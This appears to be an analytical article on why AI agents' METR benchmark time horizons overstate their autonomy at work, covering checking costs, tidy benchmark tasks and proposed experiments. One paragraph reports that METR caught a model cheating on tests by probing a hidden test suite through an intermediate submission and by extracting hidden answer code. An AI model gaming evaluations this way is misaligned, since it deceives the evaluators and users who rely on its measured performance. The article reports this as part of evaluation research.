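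Quick checks may also help to explain why agents have spread faster among programmers than in law, medicine or finance, as Anthropic suggests.

Checking software isn't always quick either, because code can pass every test and still be unfit for use. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when it is scored automatically. A test can confirm that a function returns the right number, but a maintainer also has to check that the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

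Some agents also pass tests by cheating. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one case, the model used an intermediate submission to get information about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reports that the model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how one treats such attempts. A company has the same problem on a smaller scale, because if an agent can find ways around the tests, somebody has to check how it passed them.

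The time needed to check agents' output helps explain why firms give them less work, but it is a weaker explanation for why each run is short. If reading twenty steps takes twice as long as reading ten, total reading time is the same whether the agent stops once after twenty steps or after every ten.

### Tidy tasks and real ones

METR itself lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the benchmark. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. No task involves other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. Witkin argues that the benchmark indicates almost nothing of substance about the automation of work. That is too harsh, since models with longer horizons can clearly do harder programming tasks. But his objection is a good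 reason not to convert a horizon into hours of office work.

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and depend on other people. The goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A benchmark that settles all this in advance removes much of what makes the work difficult.

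METR's human times also cause confusion because the people it hires have never seen the task before. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project can be much faster, and Naam says the difference could be as much as tenfold. A "16-hour task" might then take the engineer who would normally do it an afternoon or less.

Naam has made the most direct comparison so far between benchmark and workplace performance. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He puts the benchmark-based estimates at 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one, but those estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured directly. The 3 to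 4 hours measured for Mythos Preview is 12 to 15 times the OpenAI figure, and differences in people's familiarity with the work could account for most of that gap. The true gap should be somewhat larger, since OpenAI's agents in October probably used newer models.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. The two rows of OpenAI results above allow a rough check, if one places each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws a curve of METR's type through both:

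| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents complete 50% of the time doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's 89 days. The length they complete 80% of the time barely changed. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because each curve has only two points and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. Still, agents seem to have become much better at occasionally completing long tasks and only slightly better at reliably completing short ones. That would explain how people at the same company can see agents do impressive things and also find that they can't leave them alone with a half-hour job.

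METR's November update describes a kind of work at which models rarely succeed at all. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a program can check, but they have no such method for teaching it to choose a good research question. If this is the main reason for the gap, longer horizons on programming tasks will do little to close it for jobs that depend on judgement.

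### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Companies could test most of these explanations with data they already have or could easily collect:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Users grant too little autonomy | Raise the step limit, or turn on auto-approval, for a random half of suitable runs | Success stays the same or rises, with no more serious errors |
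| Businesses need high reliability | Compare step limits for similar jobs in which errors cost different amounts | Limits are lower where errors cost more |
| Jobs are short | Record how often agents stop because they have finished and how often because they reach a limit | Nearly all runs finish well below the limit |
| Checking is costly | Give reviewers better tools for a random half of the work | People hand over more or larger tasks |
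| Benchmark tasks are too tidy | Run the same agent on METR's tasks and on a firm's own tasks of the same human length | Success is much lower on the firm's tasks |

Random assignment matters most for the first test. People already give more freedom to agents they trust and on tasks that seem safe, so a simple comparison of supervised and unsupervised runs would make autonomy look better than it is. For the last test, people who know the firm's systems and people who don't should both attempt the firm's tasks. Otherwise, a difference in success could come from how the researchers measured human time.

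OpenAI is closest to having the necessary data, because it already groups real tasks by how long they would take a person and records whether agents completed them alone. It could also record why researchers intervened. If they mostly stepped in to rescue failing agents, the low success rates reflect the agents' limits, but if they were mostly impatient or had changed their minds, the rates understate what the agents could have done alone.
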